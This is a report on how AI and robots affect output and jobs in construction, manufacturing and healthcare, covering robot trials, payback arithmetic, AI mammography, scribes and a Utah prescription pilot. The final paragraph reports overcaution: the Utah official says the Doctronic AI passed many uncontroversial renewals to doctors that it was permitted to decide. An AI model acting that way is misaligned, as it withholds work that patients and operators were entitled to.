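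The *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) by the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade body, reports that 81 per cent of surveyed construction firms trying to hire electricians had difficulty. Of the firms that answered on the effects of data centres, 58 per cent had seen more competition for skilled workers, 49 per cent had felt pressure to raise wages and 30 per cent had lost staff more often. Only 28 per cent of all respondents had worked on a data centre in the previous year.

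The shortage is severe in some trades and places, but the industry as a whole is not booming. In the same survey, 37 per cent of firms had cut their workforce by at least 5 per cent in a year, and slightly fewer had expanded theirs by that much. More than half had seen a project other than a data centre cancelled, postponed or scaled back. Building costs rose over 7 per cent in a year in Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas, compared with 3.9 per cent nationally. Oxford Economics expects data centres to account for only 4.5 per cent of US construction in 2030, but they need so much wiring that they use a far larger share of the country's electricians.

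The general shortage is probably smaller than a widely quoted forecast suggests. Associated Builders and Contractors, another trade body, estimated that the industry needed 349,000 extra workers in 2026 and would need 456,000 in 2027. Most of those needed in 2026 were to replace retiring workers, which leaves fewer than 175,000 for growth, or about 2 per cent of the 8.4 million on construction payrolls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put actual payroll growth at 1.5 per cent in the year to October, so the gap across all trades may be fairly small.

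New recruits can't quickly replace experienced electricians. Georgia had more data-centre construction under way than any other state in mid-2026, and contractors there are struggling to staff it. In *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (Hansen, 2026), Boyd Worsham, who runs a national construction training body, says the industry puts people who have never worked on a site onto the country's biggest projects. Even after 45 years in the business, he finds those projects overwhelming. Meanwhile, an electrician who moves to a data centre is no longer wiring houses, so expanding AI can reduce other physical output.

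### A house and a data centre with free robots

Suppose a house takes a year from the first sketch to handover. The table divides that year, using invented figures, to separate the different reasons for waiting.

| Stage | Weeks today | Weeks with AI and free robots |
|---|---|---|
| Design and paperwork | 6 | Less than 1 |
| Planning and building permits | 12 | 12 |
| Work by the crews | 24 | 4 |
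| Waiting for deliveries | 4 | 4 |
| Drying, curing and inspections | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 52 | About 26 |

Robots that work day and night put in about four times as many hours a week as a normal crew, and adding more robots speeds up the work a little more. But only a few can fit in a bathroom at once, and they can't close up a wall before the pipes are in. Unlimited labour therefore cuts the time to deliver this house by about half, and nearly half the remaining time is spent on permits.

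Data centres can gain even less, because some of their steps run in parallel. Suppose local approval takes six months, and then construction takes 18 months while the electricity company spends the same time on the grid connection. Free robots might finish the building in five months, but it would then wait 13 months for power and open no sooner. If a shortage of electricians had stretched construction to 24 months, the robots would save six months out of 30. Approval may also take longer than six months. Even Texas has taken steps to slow data-centre development, as Thompson notes in *The next data center bottleneck isn’t power. It’s public support* (2026), and its governor-elect has called for a statewide moratorium.

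In AGC's survey, worker shortages were the most common cause of delay, affecting projects at 42 per cent of firms. Electrical equipment had caused delays at 29 per cent, other materials at 26 per cent, and missing approvals or inspectors at 26 per cent, with many firms giving more than one cause. Some 74 per cent had suffered a significant delay, so at least 32 per cent had delays not caused by a lack of workers. The survey understates the effect of permits, because a project that never won approval doesn't appear in a contractor's list of late ones.

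Total output depends more on how many buildings can go up at once than on how long each one takes. Free robots could staff any number of sites, so the limits would become materials and land with permission to build. Labour takes about 42 per cent of construction revenue, so free labour on site could cut the price of building by about that much, or somewhat more once subcontractors' wages are included. Materials would cost as much as before unless robots also worked in the sawmills and cement works. If towns approved no more homes than they do now, robots would make each home cheaper to build but wouldn't increase the number built. Much of the saving would then probably go to landowners, because builders could bid more for the few plots with permission.

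### What it would take to replace the crews

Bedrock began with earthmoving partly because no later stage can start until it is finished. Faster digging lets the whole project finish sooner, but if digging takes a tenth of the schedule, even instant digging makes the project only 1.1 times as fast. People would still limit the speed of construction unless machines also did the wiring, pipework and finishing. This is close work in cramped spaces, much of it done by touch. No machine in the table of site robots does the job of an electrician, the trade that contractors find hardest to hire.

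The machines would also have to hand work to one another without a person in between. A bricklaying robot that needs a mason beside it reduces the mason's work, but the project still has to wait for a mason. Standard designs would make automation easier, because a robot that had plumbed one bathroom could plumb a thousand identical ones. Katerra hoped to benefit from this kind of repetition, which would depend on developers getting permission for projects large enough to reuse a design.

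Inspectors would have to keep up as well. If robots wired a house overnight but the inspector came a week later, the plasterboard couldn't go up for a week. Inspectors could shorten that delay by checking the robots' camera recordings remotely, if building authorities accepted this. Towns could also approve a standard house once and check only the ground, drains and access at each new address, though neighbours could still object.

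## Manufacturing, where the easy tasks are already automated

Factories are easier for machines to work in than building sites because the floor is level, the light stays the same, and parts arrive in the same position thousands of times. Engineers can also redesign a product to suit a robot, for example by replacing screws with parts that snap together, and few buyers care whether a person or a machine assembled it. These advantages have made manufacturing the most automated of the five sectors. US factories still employ millions of production workers, but engineers have already tried to automate much of the work they do.

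### From sheet metal to finished car

BMW takes about 30 hours to build a car at its Munich plant, according to Seidel in *From press shop to validation*. Most large car plants divide the work roughly the same way.

| Stage | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Stamping | Press steel sheets into doors, roofs and bonnets | Change the dies, check panels, fix jams |
| Welding | Join the panels into a body, using hundreds of robots | Load some of the parts, repair the robots |
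| Painting | Spray the body | Find and polish out blemishes |
| Final assembly | Carry the body, fit windscreens, tighten some bolts | Fit wiring, hoses, carpets and trim |
| Inspection and repair | Photograph parts and flag differences | Judge unclear faults and put them right |

Welding was easy to automate because a steel door keeps its shape, so a programmer can specify every movement in advance. A wiring harness, the bundle of cables that runs through a car, hangs differently each time someone picks it up. The worker threads it behind the dashboard and feels each connector click into place. Clothing factories have the same difficulty with cloth. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), a manager at Aitu, a Chinese company that makes sewing robots, compares handling it to picking up tofu.

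Product variety also keeps people in factories, because someone has to reset the machines between products. If a machine makes one part a minute and takes two hours to set up for a new design, set-up takes about a tenth of the time in a run of 1,000 parts. In a run of 20, it takes 120 of the 140 minutes, and a machine twice as fast would save only ten minutes. A small workshop that makes parts in batches of 20 therefore gains much more from a mechanic who can change machines over quickly than from faster machines.

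AI has made most progress in inspection. BMW has used it in production since 2018 to compare images of each component with hundreds of others and check that every part is in the right place, according to Hemmerle in *Fast, efficient, reliable*. BMW Group's *Smart Data Analytics* describes a system at the Regensburg plant in which a laser marks each steel blank with its own code, so that the presses can adjust to that sheet, for instance by adding oil before shaping it. Both systems reduce waste. But when a camera detects a missing clip, someone still has to fit it and find out why it was missing.

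### Robot density

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in operation per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade association, publishes it every year. The latest figures, for 2025, come from Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026).

| Country or region | Robots per 10,000 factory employees |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 |
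| Singapore | 873 |
| Germany | 469 |
| Japan | 452 |
| United States | 323 |
| European Union | 240 |
| China | 193 |
| World | 152 |

China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59 per cent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. It ranks only 19th by robot density because it has so many factory workers. Older articles often put it far higher, and the federation's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked it third. The blogger ameliakmichael objected in *China’s Robot Density is Overstated* that this left out many of the country's workers, and estimated a density of 167. The federation has since changed its method and now gives 166 for 2024, so the 2025 figure of 193 is a rise of about 16 per cent in one year. The new method also explains why the world average of 152, which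 the federation calls a record, is lower than the 162 it published for 2023.

Robots are concentrated in a few industries. Electronics, cars, and metal and machinery took 72 per cent of the robots installed in China in 2025, according to figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Robot density, the number of robots per worker, is only a rough measure of automation. It leaves out stamping presses, bottling lines and computer-controlled lathes, and it counts a robot that welds all night the same as one that works an hour a day.

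Factories worldwide now use five million industrial robots, 9 per cent more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years ago. That is fast growth for a stock of machinery, but most new robots do jobs that robots already did elsewhere.

### What robots did to output and jobs

*Robots at Work* (Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, 2018) compares industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. It estimates that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which raised productivity by roughly 5 per cent over the period. Total employment did not fall significantly, but low-skilled workers' share of it did.

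Individual firms gained much more. In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. They found that firms that adopted robots raised output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years and employed about 10 per cent more people, while firms without robots lost jobs. In France, Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo found that 598 of 55,390 manufacturers bought robots between 2010 and 2015. These firms expanded at their competitors' expense, and employment in their industries fell overall. The Spanish gains are therefore larger than an economy would see if all its firms automated.

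Acemoglu and Restrepo also compared local labour markets across the US from 1990 to 2007. They estimated that each extra robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. The largest gains in the weak-link calculations depend on displaced workers moving into the remaining tasks, but many workers in these places apparently didn't.

Factories that adopt AI may become less productive at first. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025), which uses US Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of manufacturing firms in 2017 and 2021, links AI adoption to a 1.33 percentage point drop in productivity. Firms that expect to gain most from AI tend to be the ones that adopt it, and correcting for this raised the estimated loss to about 60 points. A loss that large is hard to believe as an average for all adopters, so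 the direction of the estimate is more reliable than its size. Older firms lost the most, partly because they dropped management practices that had worked. Over a longer period, adopters tended to overtake firms without AI. The data predate ChatGPT, and today's systems may be easier to install, but factories still have to reorganise their work around them.

### Tesla's Model 3 and a factory in the dark

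In 2017 Tesla tried to automate much of the final assembly of its new Model 3. It planned to make 5,000 a week by the end of the year, but produced only 2,425 in the whole last quarter. One robot that laid fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack kept failing to pick up the fluffy material. Engineers then tested the mats, found they didn't make the car quieter, and left them out. Tesla also scrapped an elaborate network of conveyor belts that brought parts to the line.

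Small faults compound along a production line, as they do over the steps of a robot's job. If 50 machines in a row each work 99 per cent of the time and any stoppage halts them all, the line runs about 61 per cent of the time. A person who finds a bent clip can keep the line moving by straightening it or reaching for another.

In April 2018 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated". The company kept its welding robots but replaced some other robots with people. It also put up an extra assembly line in a tent, and built 5,000 cars in the last week of June. Automating final assembly was only one cause of the delay, since Tesla also had serious trouble making battery modules in Nevada.

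A lights-out factory can run without anyone on the floor. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has operated one near Mount Fuji since 2001. Christopher Null and Brian Caulfield reported in *Fade to Black* (2003) that the factory made about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. Fanuc had advantages that Tesla lacked. It makes rigid metal parts for a product range that changes slowly, and it designs both its products and the machines that make them.

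Few factories can run entirely without people. In 2012 the journalist John Markoff visited a Philips plant in the Netherlands where 128 robot arms assembled electric shavers. It still had several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many as a sister plant in China. Shavers are small and stiff, and Philips sells millions of them, enough to recover the cost of a machine built for a single movement.

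### Humanoids on the factory floor

Humanoid robots are meant to automate the remaining tasks without requiring factories to be rebuilt. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 of them in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). For the first half, Yu (2026) gives a little over 22,000 in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, while the figures in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) imply more than 24,000. By comparison, the robotics federation expects factories to install 655,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2026.

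Shipments of humanoid robots are a poor guide to factory output because most of their recent growth came from shops, theme parks and public spaces, according to DIGITIMES. Other humanoids are still being trained. A training centre in the Chinese city of Cixi expects a little over 90 hours of useful training a day from its 40 robots combined, or about two and a quarter hours each. 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) reports that the humanoids at the carmaker Zeekr's factory had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment when its reporter visited.

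The published results from factories cover narrow jobs, and most come from the robots' makers.

| Robot and place | Job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW in South Carolina, 2025 | Loading sheet metal for a welding robot | More than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours |
| Figure 03, the same plant, 2026 | Sorting parts into trolleys | Slower than people |
| Aitu, Chinese clothing factories, 2026 | Separating and placing fabric | 97% success at separating one type of fabric, at 20–30% of a worker's efficiency |
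| G2, seat-belt parts line, 2026 | Tapping holes in aluminium parts | As little as 12.9 seconds, against 18 for a worker |
| G2, electronics factory, 2026 | One eight-hour trial | 2,283 tasks without an error |

BMW's first trial is the best documented. Assembly Magazine (2025) reported that two robots worked ten-hour shifts over 11 months. They placed metal parts on a fixture, three at a time and to within five millimetres, and a conventional robot then welded them. The targets were a cycle of 84 seconds, more than 99 per cent of loads placed correctly, and no human intervention during a shift. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists these targets but does not report whether the robots met them. Three parts every 84 seconds would be about 129 an hour, but the trial's 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours average 72 an hour. Some of the gap may be time spent waiting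 for the line, so the average is only a rough guide to the robots' speed. The forearm broke more often than any other component of the robots.

The newer Figure 03 takes unsorted parts out of large containers and arranges them in the order assembly workers will need them, a job BMW Group (2026) describes as common in car factories. BMW's head of logistics at the plant said in August the robots were still slower than people, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

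The G2 robot does better because its jobs are closer to those of an ordinary industrial robot. At its best, it taps 40 per cent more holes an hour than the worker did. It completed 2,283 tasks without an error, which suggests a failure rate below about 0.13 per cent, at least on that job and that day. But a factory owner has more reason to compare it with a cheaper machine. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs, which are hardly needed on a level factory floor.

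Companies' plans are far larger than their results so far. According to 潮新闻, the Chinese carmaker BYD planned to put more than 20,000 humanoid robots into its factories in 2026, and the sewing-machine maker Jack ordered 2,000. Hexagon Robotics is preparing to go from pilots to 1,000 of its Aeon robots, its president said in *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (Koetsier, 2026).

Tesla started making its Optimus humanoid robot in October 2026 on a line designed for a million a year, but did not disclose how many it had made. Customers will have to wait until late 2027 because of problems with the robot's hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of its own robots practise tasks (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Even a large rise in robot production could therefore add little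 to factory output at first.

### When a robot pays for itself

A factory owner buys a robot if it will soon save more than it costs. Binder's payback calculation left out repairs and assumed that nobody had to watch the robot. The following example uses invented but plausible figures and includes both repairs and supervision.

A robot costs $100,000 to buy and install. It works at half a person's speed, is scheduled to run 6,000 hours a year, and is in working order for 90 per cent of that time. A worker costs the firm $40 an hour. One supervisor, at the same pay, looks after five robots, and repairs and electricity cost $2 an hour.

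In each scheduled hour, the robot does work worth 0.5 × 0.9 × $40 = $18. Its share of the supervisor's time costs $8. After repairs and electricity, the firm saves $8 an hour, or $48,000 a year, and recovers the robot's price in 25 months. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | If worse | If better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed price | $100,000 | $200,000: 50 months | $50,000: 12.5 months |
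| Speed compared with a worker | 50% | 25%: never | 100%: 8 months |
| Time in working order | 90% | 45%: never | 100%: 20 months |
| Robots per supervisor | 5 | 2.5: never | 10: 17 months |
| Scheduled hours a year | 6,000 | 3,000: 50 months | 8,000: 19 months |

The robot's speed matters most, because doubling it shortens the payback period more than halving the price does. Below about 28 per cent of a worker's speed, the robot never pays for itself. At 25 per cent it loses a dollar an hour, so the firm would lose money even if the robot were free. Supervision is the second most important factor, because the supervisor costs the same however little the robots get done.

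Aitu's estimate that its garment robot pays for itself in 18 months looks optimistic by this measure. If a garment worker costs $5 an hour and the robot works at a quarter of human speed on the schedule above, it saves about $6,750 a year before supervision and repairs. To pay for itself in 18 months, it would have to cost about $10,000. The company may be counting on a faster robot, or on the value of work that would otherwise go undone for lack of workers. Its manager says far more garment workers leave the industry each year than robots replace.

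### A factory with free robots

Free robots as capable as people would remove the problems of speed and supervision. Replacing all 8.8 million US production workers with them would save about $620 billion a year, if each worker costs roughly $70,000 a year in pay and benefits. That is about a fifth of the value added in manufacturing, a smaller share than such robots would save in construction.

Output could rise by more, because many machines stand idle at night. A factory that works two eight-hour shifts on weekdays uses its equipment for 80 hours a week. With free robots, it could run for 160 hours and leave eight for maintenance, doubling its output without a new building. But it would need twice the steel and bought-in parts, so its suppliers would need idle machines too.

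Chip factories already run day and night, with overhead carriers moving silicon wafers between machines. An advanced chip takes about three months to pass through the factory, and adding workers wouldn't speed that up. Making more chips requires more equipment, including, for the finest patterns, lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it sold 44 in 2024. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

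Machine tools, which cut metal parts for nearly every other machine, are a less severe limit. Free robots could staff the firms that make them, so the shortage would ease over some years. Shortages of raw materials may take longer to ease. The International Energy Agency calculated in 2021 that mines had taken more than 16 years on average from discovery to first production. That time includes exploration and permits as well as digging, so robots would shorten only part of it.

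Permission limits manufacturing less than it limits construction. The first limit is capability, because machines still can't do some tasks at a useful speed. Once robots can do them, the limit is capacity. Permission can still be an obstacle. A drug manufacturer that changes its process has to convince regulators that the medicine is still the same, and unions can resist automation. Carscoops reports that workers at Hyundai have gone on strike over robots from Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai owns.

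### Running a plant with nobody in it

Robots could replace the last workers in a car plant only if they could fit soft parts and change over to a new model without a technician. Carmakers could make automation easier by redesigning the car, for instance by replacing a long wiring harness with short, stiff sections that plug together. But these changes would have to wait for a new model, and carmakers keep each model for several years.

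The plant would also lose what experienced workers know. A mechanic can often tell from a machine's vibration or noise that something is wrong. Even driving a screw takes judgement when the nut is slightly the wrong size, and an engineering professor told 潮新闻 that this is still difficult for humanoid robots. Aitu's manager expects factories to test robots on single processes until 2028 and to begin combining them across several tasks between 2028 and 2030.

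Repair would probably be the hardest factory job to automate. In a plant with 1,000 robots that each break down once in 1,000 working hours, a robot breaks down about once an hour. For the plant to have an even chance of running for 30 days without a breakdown, each robot would have to average over a century between failures. No manufacturer is likely to build robots that durable, so the plant would need robots that can find a worn bearing, take the machine apart and replace the bearing, which is work factories now give to their most skilled mechanics.

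## Healthcare delivery, where skill, permission and preference all matter

Hospitals have to treat patients as they are, whereas a carmaker can redesign a wiring harness to suit a robot. Permission and preference also restrict the use of machines far more in healthcare than in factories.

### The tasks in a clinic visit and a hospital stay

In a 20-minute clinic visit, a doctor might ask about a cough, listen to the patient's chest, choose a medicine and type up a note. A hospital stay repeats many of these tasks every day and adds operations, drips, washing and overnight monitoring. The table gives the usual position in the US, though details vary by state.

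| Task | Example | What it takes | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Deciding whether a cough is pneumonia | Thinking, plus an examination by hand | Doctors and some other licensed clinicians |
| Documentation | Writing up the visit | Thinking | Anyone can draft, a clinician signs |
| Procedures | Replacing a hip | Hands and judgement | Mostly licensed clinicians |
| Choosing medicines | Renewing blood-pressure tablets | Thinking | Licensed prescribers |
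| Giving medicines | Setting up a drip | Hands | Mostly nurses |
| Moving and washing | Turning a patient in bed | Hands | Aides with short training, or relatives |
| Observation | Noticing that a patient has become confused | Attention, at the bedside or through sensors | Anyone can watch, a nurse assesses |
| Reassurance | Sitting with a frightened patient | Presence | Anyone |

Software can already do much of the mental work in these tasks, but a licensed person usually has to approve the result. Robots can't yet reliably wash and turn patients, even though this work needs no professional licence.

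### Hiring and shortages

Healthcare expands mainly by hiring, which is why it is a standard example of Baumol's cost disease. In the year before October 2026, it added an average of 31,000 US jobs a month, about 65 per cent of the whole economy's net gain of 48,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Healthcare and social assistance together gained 470,500 jobs in the year to November, compared with 104,000 in manufacturing and 93,000 in construction, according to Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026).

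Even so, forecasters expect shortages. The World Health Organization projects a global shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries. Japan's health ministry estimated in 2024 that the country would need 570,000 more care workers by 2040 than it had in 2022. For the US, the Association of American Medical Colleges forecast a shortage of between 13,500 and 86,000 doctors by 2036. That range is wide because the forecast depends heavily on assumptions about demand, and the association has an interest in more money for medical training. These forecasts measure how much care people are expected to need, which can differ from how many workers employers are trying to hire.

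### What AI did for breast screening

If AI saves clinicians time, a health service can treat more patients without hiring. Controlled trials show how much time it saves, but few measure whether clinicians then treat more patients.

The largest such trial in cancer screening, MASAI, took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a system in which AI scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas. A radiologist still read every image in the AI group, but only the riskiest went to two. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' screen-reading work fell by 44 per cent with AI and that they detected 29 per cent more cancers. The detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to *European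 Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading without AI. The researchers had decided to call AI "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rate more than 20 per cent higher. The data were compatible with a rate between 35 per cent lower and 18 per cent higher, so AI met that standard, but the trial doesn't prove that it prevents interval cancers. Screening with AI caught a larger share of all cancers, 80.5 per cent against 73.8 per cent, with no more false alarms.

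Cutting readings by 44 per cent lowers the average from two per woman to about 1.1, which saves roughly 88,000 readings per 100,000 women. Assuming a radiologist does 50 readings an hour, this frees about 1,760 hours, or about one radiologist's working year.

The trial couldn't show whether those hours went to other patients, because the screening programme had already decided how many women to invite. Jessie Gommers, the trial's lead author, told AJMC that the freed time "might shorten the waiting times for patients", but nobody measured this. Each woman still needs a radiographer to position her and take the X-rays, and the extra cancers detected create more work for surgeons.

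### Time saved on notes

AI note-taking could affect far more visits. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note for the doctor to check. In a randomised trial described in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties used one of two scribes or worked as usual for two months. Nabla reduced the time doctors spent writing notes by 9.5 per cent compared with the control group, but Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no significant difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about three in ten visits, so heavier use might save more time.

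*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) tested whether an AI scribe improved clinicians' well-being. The University of Wisconsin ran the trial with 66 clinicians over 24 weeks, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials. All of them eventually got the scribe, but in random order, so those still waiting served as the comparison. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes, and that clinicians were less exhausted.

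Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a larger study that did count patients, using more than two years of data from five US hospitals. Clinicians who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation and saw about half a patient more each week. Healthcare Dive reports this as a 1.7 per cent increase in visits, worth $167 a month per clinician. If a clinician sees patients four days a week, the time saved is just over an hour, enough for two or three 25-minute visits, so about a fifth of it became extra visits. Clinicians chose whether to use a scribe, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

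The gain is likely small in part because the time is saved in small pieces. A doctor who finishes each note a minute sooner can't see another patient in that minute, and the clinic may have booked its appointments weeks ago. In simulated primary care visits, documentation fell from 36.3 to 11.2 per cent of the visit, but visits did not become significantly shorter, according to *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*. Even if documentation took no time and clinics filled all the time saved with more visits, the 1/*h* bound would limit them to 1.57 times as many visits.

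Emergency departments may be even less able to use the time that AI scribes save. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* links scribes to 73 fewer seconds of documentation per patient, or about 24 minutes over a 20-patient shift, but when patients are waiting for a bed, the doctor can't use that time to bring them in sooner.

### Advice for doctors, and AI that finishes the visit

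AI can also suggest a diagnosis or warn of a mistake. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence for this where AI points out something in an image, as in breast screening and colonoscopy. Results are more mixed when doctors must reason from a patient's history. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 US doctors worked through written cases. Those randomly given GPT-4 scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for those without it, and neither group was significantly faster. GPT-4 alone did better than both groups, so the doctors had apparently ignored some good advice.

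Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to study a system that ran in the background and alerted clinicians to possible errors. Robert Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in 2025. Clinicians who had the system made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. This is better care, but it doesn't mean the clinics treated more people.

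A trial at an eye clinic in Bangladesh found a large rise in patients per specialist. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported in 2023 on 105 clinic days, randomly assigned to use AI or not. On AI days, software examined photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, and patients without serious damage could finish their visit without seeing the specialist. Each specialist completed 1.59 visits an hour on those days, compared with 1.14 on other days, an increase of about 40 per cent. However, Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, and a diabetic eye check is an unusually narrow task. One likely reason the gain was so much larger than with scribes is that the software removes some visits from the doctor's day, while a scribe shortens only one part of a visit.

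### Why there are still so many radiologists

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. In 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016. Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine *Works in Progress* that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay was around $520,000.

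Part of the explanation is that radiologists do much else besides reading scans. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They also discuss results with other doctors, supervise scans, teach, and carry out procedures such as guiding a needle into a tumour. If AI doubled the speed of reading, each scan would take 18 per cent less of a radiologist's time overall, so a 22 per cent rise in the number of scans would keep every radiologist as busy as before.

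Demand can easily rise by that much. Guidelines have recently extended breast screening to women in their forties and early seventies. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, this is expected to add to the workload of programmes that already lack radiologists. Doctors also tend to order more scans when scanning gets cheaper and faster.

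The figures come from a period when most AI products detected one or a few problems and a radiologist signed the final report, so they are weak evidence about a system that could read any scan and sign the report itself. Such a system could do to radiology what the eye software did in Bangladesh, but hospitals would need permission to use it that way.

### Robots at the bedside

Robots' limited skill is the main obstacle to having them move and wash patients. Japan has subsidised care robots for more than a decade, but a 2019 national survey of over 9,000 care institutions found that only about one in ten had introduced any.

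The anthropologist James Wright, who did fieldwork in a Japanese nursing home, saw that some care robots went unused because they added work for the staff they were meant to help. The home tried a lifting machine called Hug, which was supposed to protect carers' backs, but carers gave it up after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Pepper, a small humanoid robot, led exercise sessions, but a carer had to stand beside it and copy its movements so that residents would join in.

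The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka (2021) found more benefit in Japanese nursing homes. They used regional differences in robot subsidies to separate the robots' effect from other differences between homes that bought them and homes that didn't. Homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less difficulty keeping staff. Many of the devices were sensors that monitor residents in bed or aids for lifting, which made the work easier but still left it to staff. Better retention would help a country short of carers, but the robots didn't enable homes to look after their residents with fewer people.

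Newer machines attempt the care itself. In 2025 Reuters watched AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid from Waseda University in Tokyo, roll a volunteer onto his side in a laboratory, the movement a carer uses to change a nappy or prevent bedsores. The project's leader didn't expect the robot to be ready for care homes before about 2030. It would have to be very reliable, because a failed turn could break a frail person's hip. On a ward where 14 patients need turning every three hours, a robot would make 112 turns a day, and with a 99.9 per cent success rate it would fail about once every nine days.

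Hospitals have made more use of robots that carry things. Moxi, a wheeled robot with one arm, takes medicines, samples and supplies between departments, and its maker says the robots had made over a million deliveries by 2025. Moxi saves nurses some walking but doesn't touch patients.

### Surgery without a surgeon's hands

Most surgical robots in hospitals, including the widely used da Vinci, move only when a surgeon moves the controls. A few machines have done part of an operation by themselves.

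| Robot | Tested on | What it did by itself |
|---|---|---|
| ROBODOC, from 1992 | Patients | Cut a cavity in the thigh bone for a hip implant, following a surgeon's plan |
| STAR, 2022 | Live pigs | Stitched together two ends of intestine through small incisions, under supervision |
| SRT-H, 2025 | Eight gallbladders from dead pigs | Clipped and cut the duct and artery, part of removing a gallbladder |

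Machines have cut patients' bones for over 30 years because bone keeps its shape once someone has fixed it in place. Soft tissue is harder for machines to cut because it stretches, slips and bleeds. SRT-H, a robotic surgery system from Johns Hopkins University, learned from recordings of surgeons and could correct its own mistakes, such as a missed grasp. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders in its test, though more slowly than a surgeon. Eight successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69 per cent, and the gallbladders came from dead animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. The result shows that software can learn a delicate sequence of 17 steps, but hospitals would need far stronger evidence before trying it on patients.

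### Utah's AI prescriptions

Renewing a prescription involves no physical work, so it shows the effect of a permission limit alone. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. In January 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) used its power under state law to relax rules for new technology and made a 12-month agreement that lets Doctronic, an AI service, renew prescriptions.

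To renew a prescription through Doctronic's AI system, a patient chooses one of about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctronic's doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system may then act alone, calling a clinician only when its own rules require it. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, it can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs.

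Utah has authorised a way to renew prescriptions without a doctor, but few patients have renewed one that way. In July doctors were still checking every renewal. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, so the pilot can't have saved doctors much time yet. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, said the system had been too cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

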